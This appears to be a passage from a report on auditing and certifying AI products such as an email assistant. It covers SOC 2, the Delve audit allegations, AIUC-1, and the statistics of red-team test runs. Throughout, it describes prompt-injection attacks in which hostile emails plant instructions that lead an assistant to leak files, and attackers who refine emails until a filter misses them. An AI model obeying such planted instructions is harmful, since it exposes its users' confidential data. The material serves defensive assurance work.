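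In the Cloud Security Alliance's public register, STAR for AI Level 2 adds an independent assessment to the self-completed questionnaire of Level 1. How much this helps depends on what the assessor examined. An assessor who follows the Alliance's audit guidelines would check the technical enforcement behind the approval claim, but wouldn't require any particular result from the vendor's red-team exercises. The buyer should find out which kind of assessment supports a Level 2 listing and ask for the findings.

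### The Delve allegations

All of these reports and certificates depend on an outsider examining the evidence. In 2026 an anonymous writer accused the compliance company Delve of selling reports without any such examination, which Delve denies.

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. It went through the startup programme Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025, promising to use AI to make companies compliant in days. In December 2025 its clients received an email alleging that a public spreadsheet had exposed their confidential audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. On 18 March 2026 a writer who claimed to work for one of those clients published a long investigation under the name DeepDelver.

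The central allegation in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) is that the company itself wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had seen evidence, and that audit firms then signed them. A SOC 2 report is valuable because the auditor is independent. If the allegation is true, the reports were self-attestation signed by an accountant, which is worse than ordinary self-attestation because buyers believed that somebody had checked.

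The best-known evidence comes from the leaked files, where DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and searched them for sentences typical of a Delve report. A sentence about security software on employees' devices and a nonsensical one about cloud infrastructure each appeared in 493 reports, and an ungrammatical one about security policies appeared in 492. These searches show that nearly all the reports shared certain sentences, which is a narrower finding than the common summary of 493 near-identical reports. DeepDelver also asserts that the rest of the text was the same apart from each client's signature, short company description, network diagram and organisation chart. The sentence counts support that assertion but don't prove it.

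Shared wording in a system description could be fairly innocent. Many small companies rent the same cloud services and buy the same security software, and a template saves them time. Identical test results are much harder to explain. Of the leaked reports, 259 were Type 2, and DeepDelver found that all 259 gave the same conclusions for four controls:

| Control | Conclusion in all 259 reports |
|---|---|
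| Policies for responding to security incidents | Not testable, because no incidents occurred |
| Telling staff about significant changes in key roles | Not testable, because no such changes occurred |
| Deleting customers' data when they leave | Not testable, because no customers left |
| Maintaining cybersecurity insurance | Not testable, because no cyber incidents occurred |

Auditors do sometimes write conclusions like these, since an emergency plan may go unused during the period. But here they appear for every client. Suppose each company independently had only a 5% chance of a significant change in a key role during its three-month period. The chance that none of the 259 had one would be 0.95^259, or about 1 in 590,000. With a 1% chance for each company it would be about 7%, so the argument depends on how common such changes are, but 1% is very low for young companies that are hiring.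 The conclusion about insurance is odd for a different reason, which is that an auditor can check whether a company has a policy without waiting for an attack.

Delve's main answer to this evidence is that the files were drafts. In an email to clients that DeepDelver reproduces, chief executive Karun Kaushik called the claims false and said the leaked spreadsheet contained links to "draft audit reports". A draft might contain standard text that an auditor later replaces with real findings. DeepDelver replies that some drafts already contained the auditor's final verdict before the client had supplied its company description or signature. This suggests that the conclusions came from a template, but it doesn't establish what the auditors did next. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' own records of their tests would settle that.

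DeepDelver also gives first-hand testimony as a client of Delve. The platform allegedly offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and Delve marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. The client's public "trust page" listed a penetration test and a data-recovery exercise before any work had begun, and the client never carried out either. DeepDelver is anonymous and has a grievance, and admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when software drafted false answers to a buyer's questionnaire.

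Kaushik and the chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, responded publicly in April. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that they denied providing fake audits and attributed the posts to "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor" who had bought the service under false pretences and stolen data. They said that DeepDelver had mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and ignored more than 600 automated tests on the platform, and that policy templates are standard across the industry. Kaushik also apologised that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard, and offered all customers free new audits and penetration tests from a new network of auditors.

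Y Combinator has parted ways with Delve, and Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal* that technology firms were distancing themselves from it. According to the consultancy Development Corporate, Accorp, one of the two audit firms that DeepDelver says handled nearly all of Delve's recent clients, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve. If the denial is accurate, an important part of DeepDelver's account is wrong. These reactions don't show who is right, because an investor or customer may leave simply to protect its reputation.

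IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that, if Delve's certifications were flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones that face liability and regulators. Delve's name has also come up in litigation over a data breach at Mercor, which recruits contractors for AI work. The breach followed a compromise of the open-source software LiteLLM. But at least one of the suits names Mercor as the only defendant, according to ComplianceHub. That suit, *Deboni v. Mercor*, is a class action filed on 1 April 2026 in the Northern District of California, and it alleges that Mercor failed to protect contractors' personal information. A court could decide such a suit without ruling on whether Delve's reports were genuine.

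### Fraud and the limits of an honest audit

If DeepDelver is right, a buyer cannot recognise a genuine SOC 2 report by its appearance. The leaked reports had the standard sections, a list of tests and an auditor's licence number. The case shows much less about whether SOC 2 is a good method, because people can forge the results of any method, including red-teaming. Switching to a more reputable auditor would solve only the problem of fraud, since even an honest SOC 2 examination of the email assistant would not give the buyer an attack success rate.

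Some features of the SOC 2 market make weak audits more likely. Zeltser notes that auditors who work quickly and keep their clients happy win repeat business. The vendor pays for the report and mostly wants a favourable one, and many buyers just check that it exists. DeepDelver describes large customers that never opened the report.

A further conflict arises when an audit firm owns part of the company whose software prepares its clients for the audit. In RISCPoint's press release *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), the compliance consultant Jake Nix writes that a growing number of firms hold such stakes. Nix argues that the AICPA's code forbids this and that disclosure can't cure it. RISCPoint gains from the criticism because it competes with cheap automated compliance, but the argument is sound, because an auditor who finds that the software's standard controls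 don't work would reduce the value of the auditor's own investment.

The profession's main safeguard is peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine a selection of its work. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers to examine SOC 2 engagements more closely. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers should ask how a firm uses compliance platforms, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the answers are worrying, reviewers may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests.

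Copied conclusions are much easier to spot by comparing reports than by reading one. A single report with a copied conclusion can look normal, since a small company could plausibly have had no security incidents in three months. If five reports state that conclusion in the same ungrammatical sentence, this suggests that the text was copied.

The AICPA's guidance doesn't mention Delve, but it is relevant to the company's defence. The AICPA says engagements do not meet professional standards when their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical because nobody designed them around the client's own risks. Templates may well be normal for a vendor's policies, but they don't excuse an auditor who reaches the same findings about every client, even if nobody intended to deceive anyone.

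However, a new audit firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after the firm enrols in the programme, according to a Lema blog post. In that time, the firm could sign hundreds of reports while truthfully describing itself as enrolled. Buyers can ask for the firm's latest completed review and treat the absence of one as a reason to look more closely.

DeepDelver's account also suggests some simpler checks. Delve allegedly cut its price to $6,000 for SOC 2, an ISO 27001 certificate (the international standard for information security) and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the entire fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. The client never got the test and received only an automated scan. It then lost several deals after potential customers asked to see the penetration-test report and the latest risk assessment. Those customers protected themselves by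 asking for the documents behind the report, which takes an email or two.

### Certificates that include tests of the agent

Newer schemes include tests of the product, which are meant to fill the gap left by SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. The most prominent is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also deals in insurance for agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some concern policies and documents, as in other schemes. Under others, outside specialists must test the agent at least every three months, for example by attempting prompt injections or checking whether it makes tool calls it shouldn't.

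This is much closer to the kind of evidence the email assistant's buyer needs. Testers would send the assistant hostile emails and record what it did. Quarterly testing also suits a product whose model may change several times a year. The vendor could still replace the model the day after a test, but the new model would be tested within about three months. Under an annual examination, it could go untested for nearly a year.

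AIUC revises the standard every quarter. New attacks appear constantly, so a fixed list of tests would soon become easy to prepare for. Certificates from different quarters may therefore rest on different requirements, and a buyer comparing two vendors should ask which version each one met.

A certificate also leaves out information that the tests produced. Suppose testers attack the email assistant and a competitor's assistant 500 times each, succeeding 4 times against the first and 20 times against the second. If the scheme accepts both results, both vendors get the same certificate. The buyer therefore needs the test report as well. A vendor with a certificate already has the report, so it has little excuse for not sharing at least a summary.

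In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC on a joint certification that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

The combination makes sense for a product like the email assistant because SOC 2 is well suited to the access reviews and the deletion of prompts, and AIUC-1's tests address the agent's behaviour. Buyers may give the accountant's opinion too much weight, though. An accountant may be able to confirm that a testing firm ran 500 attacks and reported the results accurately, but that isn't evidence that the attacks were representative of what a determined attacker would try.

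AIUC's involvement in insurance could make its standard stricter or more lenient. The argument for stricter is that an insurer that certifies and covers unsafe agents pays claims when they fail, and it learns from each claim which tests failed to predict the problem. A SOC 2 auditor, by contrast, earns the same fee whether or not its client later suffers a breach.

This argument works only if the organisation that writes the standard bears a substantial share of the losses. A company that designs the insurance and earns a commission on every policy sold, while other insurers pay the claims, has a reason to keep the certificate easy enough for most applicants to obtain. A young company may also care more about signing up well-known customers than about claims that arrive years later. Even an insurer that pays every claim has little financial reason to test for harms its policies exclude, which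 might include the embarrassment of a leaked email that costs nobody any money.

The conflict is smaller if the testers and auditors are independent of AIUC and their fees don't depend on whether the vendor passes or buys insurance. The buyer can ask the vendor whether it has to buy a policy to get the certificate, who carries the insurance risk, and how many applicants fail. It would be a bad sign if nobody ever failed, although a low failure rate could also mean that vendors fix their problems before they apply.

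The AICPA has its own interests. It writes the SOC 2 criteria, runs the peer reviews of firms that use them, and will now put its name to a joint product that gives those firms new work. It also has a reason to want rigorous certification, since its reputation suffers if certified agents fail publicly. But a buyer shouldn't treat its endorsement as a neutral judgement that AIUC-1 is the best available standard.

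### Whether certified vendors suffer fewer breaches

The most direct way to find out whether any of these documents is worth having would be to compare breach rates at vendors with and without them, but a simple comparison could easily mislead. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 vendors with a SOC 2 report had a breach last year, against 40 of 1,000 without one. The report might have halved the risk, or vendors that can afford an examination may already have had larger security teams and would have had fewer breaches without it.

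A study could also err in the opposite direction, finding more recorded breaches among certified vendors even if certification made them safer. Preparing for SOC 2 usually means improving logs and alerts, so vendors with reports may detect breaches that others miss. They also tend to sell to large companies, which are more attractive targets and often require vendors by contract to disclose incidents.

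Researchers could do better by following the same vendors before and after their first examination, or by comparing companies of similar size that sell similar products. A comparison group may be hard to find. Zeltser describes a SOC 2 report as the baseline expectation for software vendors that sell to large companies, so vendors without one are likely to be unusual in other ways. Researchers would probably learn more if they took only vendors with reports and compared them by number of exceptions, length of the period covered and choice of auditor.

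Even good data on vendor breaches would omit some of the most important failures of an email assistant. A planted instruction could make the assistant forward a customer's price list to a stranger without anyone breaking into the vendor's systems. The vendor could have completed every access review on time and could correctly report no breach.

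## Which audit tests still work on a language model

Auditors' methods were designed for people and conventional software, so they still work on most of the email assistant, including its mail server, file store and deletion schedule. They work less well on controls in which the language model itself makes the decision. An auditor who tests those controls like any other program can get a clean result that is only weak evidence that the controls work.

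### Inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry (asking the staff), observation (watching them work), inspection (reading the records) and re-performance (carrying out the control again independently). Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control works.

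Auditors outside finance use the same four tests. To test the vendor's quarterly access review, an auditor could ask the manager about it, sit in on one, read the records of the last four reviews, and repeat one by comparing the list of open accounts with the list of current employees.

All four are less straightforward when the control is a language model:

- Inquiry: the vendor's engineers can explain how they built the assistant. Asking the assistant whether it obeys instructions hidden in emails is not worth much, because its reply is just more output from the model under test.
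- Observation: under the British standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 330* (the FRC is the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK), an observation is pertinent only at the moment the auditor makes it. A demonstration in which the assistant ignores a planted instruction is one run.
- Inspection: this works well on logs, settings and the vendor's standing instructions. It doesn't work on the model, which consists of billions of numbers. No auditor can look up the line that decides which emails count as attacks.
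- Re-performance: sending an old email through the model again may give a different answer even if the original record is accurate. The auditor does better to read the email, decide what the right answer was, and compare.

### The test of one

Many auditors test an automated control only once per scenario, a practice called the test of one. Suppose a purchasing system requires a second approval for orders above $10,000. An auditor enters an order for $12,000 and sees the system hold it, then enters one for $8,000 and sees it go through. Those two orders are the whole test, although the system handles thousands of orders a year.

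The FRC's standard justifies it by "the inherent consistency of IT processing", and the Journal of Accountancy described an American standard with the same reasoning in 2001. The practice depends on three premises:

- The same input gives the same output.
- The program has not changed since the test.
- One case stands for its class, so that an order for $12,000 shows what happens to an order for $50,000.

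Auditors check whether a program has changed by testing general IT controls, such as the rules on who may alter it and who approves changes. If these general controls work and the control being tested hasn't changed, the PCAOB lets an auditor rely on an earlier year's test, a practice it calls benchmarking. The FRC requires a new test at least every third year. Under both standards, a change to the data a program relies on can matter as much as a change to its code. For example, a program that calculates interest correctly will give wrong answers if somebody corrupts its table of rates.

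The PCAOB also gives an example in which one case does not represent the rest. A programmer designs a control assuming that a file will contain only positive amounts, and the control fails when the company starts posting credits, which are negative. With conventional code, someone can read the rule and see that positive and negative amounts need separate tests.

### An injection filter and the code around it

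Suppose the email assistant's vendor adds a filter against prompt injection. A second language model labels each incoming email safe or hostile, and ordinary code quarantines any email labeled hostile before it reaches the assistant.

Like any language model, the filter may label the same email differently on different runs. The vendor can largely fix this by having the filter give each email a single score and compare it with a fixed threshold. Then only emails that score very close to the threshold might get different labels.

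Whether an auditor can tell if the filter has changed depends partly on who runs the model. A vendor that hosts an open-weight model itself can show the auditor a log of every change, but a vendor that rents its model may not know when the model changes. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the seller doesn't let customers modify the code, because changes are then unlikely. That reasoning doesn't hold for a rented language model, because the provider can change it even though customers can't.

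An auditor can't assume that one test case represents its class, even if the vendor makes the filter perfectly repeatable and never changes it. *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (AUASB, 2021), part of an Australian auditing standard, lists the ability to "consistently apply predefined business rules" as a benefit of IT, but the filter has no predefined rule that an auditor could read. It might catch "forward the password file to this address" and miss the same request in Portuguese, or in a message that looks like a notice from the IT department. Nobody can sort all possible emails into groups that the filter treats alike, so a successful test is only weak evidence about emails other than the one tested.

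All three premises hold for the quarantine code. The auditor can feed it the label "hostile" once and check that the email goes to quarantine. Some systems let mail through when the filter crashes or takes too long to answer, so it is also worth running one test with the filter switched off to see whether this system does.

An auditor therefore has to find out which component makes each decision before choosing a test. Both the filter and the quarantine code run without human help, so the label "automated control" doesn't distinguish them. The label can also lead auditors to underestimate the risk, because under the PCAOB's standard they generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided the general IT controls work.

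### Sampling a model as if it were a clerk

Auditors can reasonably reply that people are inconsistent too, and that auditors have tested their work for decades. An older international standard, which Chartered Accountants Ireland reproduces, warns that auditors cannot assume a person applies a control consistently. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* has auditors design procedures to test that consistency. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails. On this view, the auditor should test the filter as they would test a clerk, by examining a sample of its work.

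The usual method is attribute sampling, in which the auditor draws items at random, marks each as pass or fail, and uses the results to bound the failure rate. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent items all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 5%, 59 items all pass only 4.8% of the time. An auditor who samples 59 items and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

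Smaller samples support much weaker statements:

| Items tested, all clean | Highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single failure among the 59 items raises the bound from 5% to about 7.8%. The auditor would have needed to test 93 items, with no more than one failure, to keep the bound below 5%.

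In practice, auditors often test fewer items. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* gives typical guidance as 2 items for a monthly control, 8 for a weekly one and 30 for a control that operates daily or more often. If 8 of a monthly control's 12 operations in a year had failed, an auditor testing 2 of them would still find no failures about 9% of the time. Such small samples are defensible only because auditors combine them with other evidence, such as inquiry and the results of related controls.

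Sample sizes also depend on the auditor's judgement. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* found that audit firms' methods varied substantially, and that there was too little evidence of how auditors had made the key judgements behind their sample sizes. A buyer who reads "we tested a sample and noted no exceptions" should ask how many items the auditor tested.

Sampling works for much of what a language model does. If the buyer wants to know how often the email assistant addresses a reply to the wrong customer, an auditor can draw 59 replies at random from last month's mail and check the recipients. These mistakes arise in ordinary use, so last month's error rate is a reasonable guide to next month's as long as the vendor doesn't change the model.

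### Where the comparison with a clerk fails

The same procedure would be nearly useless for the injection filter. If one incoming email in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 59 emails has about a 0.6% chance of containing even one. A clean result would show that the filter handles ordinary mail properly, but not whether it stops attacks.

The auditor could sample from a collection of known attacks instead, but the 5% bound would then apply only to that collection, and a real attacker can use other attacks. IRMI's *Efficient Samples for Control and Audit* states the usual assumption that errors are randomly distributed through the items. Random selection can cope with clustered errors even without that assumption, but it doesn't help if next month's emails come from someone who is looking for the cluster.

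Even an unskilled attacker benefits from repetition. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the filter has a 55% chance of passing the 59-item test without a failure. Someone who sends it 100 different attacks has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A skilled attacker would do better by learning from each attempt.

Fraudsters also look for careless clerks, and auditors know that deliberate attempts call for different tests. The FRC's standard suggests unannounced or unpredictably timed procedures where fraud is a concern. But a clerk who receives a third strange request in one morning will probably become suspicious and warn colleagues, whereas the filter processes each email separately unless the vendor has built something that detects the pattern.

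A model's failures can also affect many companies at once. If 1,000 companies use the same assistant, an attacker can buy a subscription, practise on their own mailbox until an email works, and send that email to all 1,000. It may not work every time, but the companies' failures are not independent. Human controls can also share a fault, such as an error in a training manual, but rarely across a thousand unrelated companies.

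Finally, a single failure may be enough for a breach. If an assistant emails a file of passwords to a stranger, later checks cannot undo the disclosure. Financial auditors can tolerate some deviations because companies have later chances to catch an error. COSO, an American body that publishes a widely used framework for internal control, describes one such case in its new guidance on generative AI. An AI process failed to record an expense, and the accounting team noticed during its month-end checks and adjusted the books the following month.

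The clerk comparison works for accidental errors but not for attacks. A 5% error rate could be acceptable for draft replies that a person corrects, but it would be far too high for a filter that is the only thing keeping an attacker out of the company's files.

### COSO's guidance and the auditing standards

COSO, a joint initiative of five accounting and auditing organisations, published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* on 23 February (COSO, 2026). In it, Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026) apply COSO's existing framework to generative AI. They say that generative AI, unlike the rule-based bots covered in earlier COSO guidance, is "probabilistic, not deterministic", so companies should treat its outputs as claims that need validation.

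The guidance advises companies to put prompts, model versions and connections to data sources under the same kind of change control as other IT assets, with approvals and a version history. It also advises them to reassess the risk before a significant change affects operations, including a change made by the vendor. These steps make it much more likely that the program in use is still the one the auditor tested, as the audit assumes.

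For testing, Emett and colleagues list five approaches that companies can combine:

- People review the outputs, either by redoing all the work or by checking a sample chosen according to risk.
- Testers run the system on a prepared set of cases, including unusual ones.
- The company compares the outputs of independent models, or compares a model with a conventional algorithm.
- Software monitors outputs for anomalies and gradual changes.
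- An outside party reviews or certifies the model.

None of the five tests is the "test of one", in which an auditor checks an automated control a single time. Comparing models gives limited assurance against prompt injection because the models may miss the same attacks. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing, and an attacker will look for emails that fool both.

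Elsewhere the guidance recommends separate evaluations alongside routine monitoring, including "simulated adversarial exercises". These exercises are the right kind of test for an injection filter, but they are easy to skip because they are only one option in a list. Emett and colleagues also set no sample sizes or acceptable failure rates. They wrote mainly for companies that use AI, and secondarily for auditors.

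Their most interesting suggestion is that "control failure" may have to be redefined. A company would set tolerances for accuracy, data leakage, bias and other qualities instead of using a single pass or fail. Different uses need different tolerances. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY contrasts AI that helps book a holiday with AI that performs heart surgery. For leaks caused by attackers, a tolerance also needs to specify how many attempts the attacker is allowed.

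The auditing standards have changed less. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) acknowledged in its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) that companies' use of emerging technology may create new challenges for auditors. But it gave low priority to re-examining how its standards describe the limits of an audit, because it had found nothing in that description inappropriate for the technology then in general use.

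In August 2026 the IAASB proposed revisions to three standards on audit evidence, including ISA 330. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the board chose principles over technology-specific rules, and the board is taking comments until 15 December. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises the main changes to ISA 330, which cover tests of controls and the use of evidence from earlier periods. The summary does not mention separate treatment of automated controls that contain a model.

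The IAASB's approach is defensible because detailed rules about language models would date quickly. The existing principle also gives the right answer if auditors apply it thoughtfully. They need to test an automated control only once because it behaves consistently, so they shouldn't apply that shortcut to a control that doesn't. The risk is that a busy auditor will test a language model only once without considering whether it behaves consistently.

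### Sorting the email assistant's controls

The email assistant's auditor can ask, for each control, whether a person, ordinary code or a model decides the outcome, and whether an attacker can influence it.

| Control | Kind of test | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The mail server rejects messages without approval | Once per scenario | Tries to send an unapproved new message, reply, forward and calendar invitation |
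| The assistant can open only files its user may open | Once per scenario | Requests a forbidden file through each search tool |
| A scheduled job deletes prompts after 30 days | Once per storage location | Plants a marked prompt and looks for it on day 31 |
| The vendor's staff review access every quarter | All four reviews | Reads the records and repeats one review |
| The assistant addresses replies correctly | Sample | Checks the recipients of randomly chosen replies |
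| The filter lets ordinary mail through | Sample | Checks randomly chosen emails for false alarms |
| Employees read messages before approving them | Sample and adversarial test | Reviews past approvals and submits misleading drafts |
| The filter catches hostile mail | Adversarial test | Attacks the filter and revises the attacks that fail |
| The assistant resists prompt injections | Adversarial test | Attacks the assistant with the filter on and off |

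To test the mail server and file permissions, the auditor should send commands directly to the server or search tool rather than through the assistant, because the assistant might decline to send an unapproved message even if the server has no approval check. Each route out of the company also needs its own test, because a programmer who covered replies and forwards may have forgotten that a calendar invitation can carry text to an outsider.

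Verifying deletion takes slightly more than one test. The marked prompt shows that the deletion job works on the database, but copies may survive in logs and backups, so the auditor has to check those too. The job could also have failed on some nights. Its log usually records failures, and software can check the entries for every night of the year, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. There are also few enough access reviews to check them all.

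The approval step is the hardest to classify because it combines two controls. The server can guarantee that somebody clicked "approve", and one test per route is enough to confirm this. The second control depends on that person reading the message. An employee who approves 200 messages a day may stop reading them, and a sample of past approvals might show that most took under two seconds. An attacker can exploit this habit by getting the assistant to draft a message that looks routine but has the wrong file attached. The auditor should submit some drafts like that and count how many the employees approve.

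An adversarial test can still measure how often the filter or the assistant resists attacks. The auditor should test the assistant with the filter off as well as on. If the assistant resists almost no attacks on its own, the vendor's 99% depends almost entirely on the filter, and a single malicious email that gets past it is likely to succeed.

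## How many test runs a claim needs

Suppose testers attack the email assistant 300 times and it resists every attack. Its failure rate may still be above zero, since an assistant that fails once in a thousand attacks would pass this test about three times in four. But the result does put an upper limit on the rate, which is about 1% if the 300 runs are independent. That is just enough to support the vendor's claim of 99% resistance. The limit is much higher if the runs repeat the same few attacks, and it rises further if the judge overlooks some failures.

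### The limit from a clean test

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant fails in a single run, meaning that the attack works. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in attribute sampling. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean test, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

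Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 clean runs, the rule gives a limit of 3/300, or 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.99%. The smallest number of clean runs that brings the exact limit below 1% is 299.

People usually describe this result as "below 1% with 95% confidence". This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a test of 300 runs would come out clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this assistant's rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the buyer had reason to believe before the test.

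A product needs a failure rate well below 1% to have a good chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. An assistant that fails in exactly 1% of attacks will almost always fail at least once in 300 runs, and one that fails in 0.23% of attacks still has only a 50% chance of no failures. One or two failures therefore don't refute the vendor's claim.

### When some runs fail

For a test with *k* failures, the upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

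Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. The solution, which software finds numerically, is the upper end of the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval.

| Failures | Upper limit after 300 runs | Runs needed for a limit below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

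A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. For three failures in 300 runs, the interval is 0.2% to 2.9%.

These limits hold only if the vendor reports every test. If the true success rate is 1% and the vendor runs ten separate tests of 300 attacks, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one test with no successful attacks to show buyers. A vendor that keeps adding runs until the figures look good creates a similar problem. Buyers should ask how many tests the vendor ran and whether it fixed the number of runs in advance.

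Many developers calculate error bars with a simpler formula, which was already standard in other sciences when Miller (2024), of Anthropic, urged AI researchers to adopt it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If *s* is the observed failure rate, its standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and the 95% interval is *s* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

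The normal approximation works well for a benchmark with thousands of questions and a score of, say, 70%, but badly for rare failures. Three failures in 300 runs give an interval from −0.1% to 2.1%, and no failures give an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the assistant never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas usually make error bars far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. With rare failures, even a large test may not be enough, because three failures in 3,000 runs still give a lower limit below zero, which the exact interval avoids.

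A buyer choosing between two assistants can apply Miller's advice on comparisons by sending both the same attacks and analysing the difference on each one. This removes much of the noise caused by some attacks being harder than others. Even so, in Miller's worked example a tester needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points.

### Repeated prompts

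The vendor's 300 runs might consist of 15 attack emails sent 20 times each. If the assistant ignores an email the first time, it will probably ignore it again, so the repeat adds less information than a new email would. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per email and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between emails. A repeat run is as informative as a new email when ρ is 0 and adds nothing when ρ is 1.

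With 20 runs per email and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. Dividing 300 by 10.5 gives an effective sample of about 29 runs, which raises the limit from 1% to about 10%. The test no longer supports a claim of 99% resistance, or even 95%.

| Correlation | Effective number of runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 10% |
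| 1 | 15 | 18% |

The effective sample size is an approximation, but the choice of ρ matters far more than the approximation error. When no attack succeeds, the results don't vary, so the tester can't estimate ρ from them and has to use earlier tests in which some attacks worked.

Correlations differ widely between published benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at about 0.74 for school maths problems generated from the same template, and about 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. A tester who drew 100 maths problems from only 10 templates and ignored the clustering would report 95% intervals that contained the true score about half the time. Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from separate problems, raised this coverage to between 93% and 98%. The correction worked less well when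 the score was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Qiu suggests that the variation between templates may have been poorly estimated, or that the simple formula may leave out relevant details of the sampling plan, but could not fully separate the two causes. Neither benchmark involves attacks, so these values are only a rough guide for the email assistant.

The correction can be large in real evaluations. When Miller recalculated the standard error for an Anthropic model on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the naive figure.

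Testers who can write 300 different attacks should usually do that rather than run 15 attacks many times each. The gain from repeats also diminishes quickly. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats reduces it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get steadier answers, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

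A few repeats are still worthwhile because they show whether an attack works rarely or reliably. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 runs of the same request 92.5% of the time, and that using three runs raised agreement to 95%. For agents, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends separating variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show either.

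### Failures the judge misses

A clean test shows only that the judge found no failures. If the judge misses a fifth of failures and never raises a false alarm, a true failure rate of *p* appears as 0.8*p*, so the tester has to divide the upper limit on the failure rate by 0.8. For the 15 emails sent 20 times each, this raises the limit from about 10% to about 12%.

The tester also has to estimate how often the judge misses failures. If the judge catches 40 of 50 known failures, its estimated catch rate is 80%, but the exact 95% interval extends from 66% to 90%. If the true catch rate were 66%, the limit on the assistant's failure rate would be about 15%.

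When the judge also raises false alarms, testers can use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. If the judge flags a share *f* of runs, catches a share *a* of real failures and correctly passes a share *b* of clean runs, the estimated failure rate is

(*f* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

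Suppose the judge flags 2% of runs, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. The estimated failure rate is about 1.3%. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of clean runs instead, the estimate falls to zero. When failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate substantially. Having a person read every flagged run largely solves this, and it takes little time when few runs are flagged. Finding missed failures takes more work, because someone has to read a sample of the runs the judge passed.

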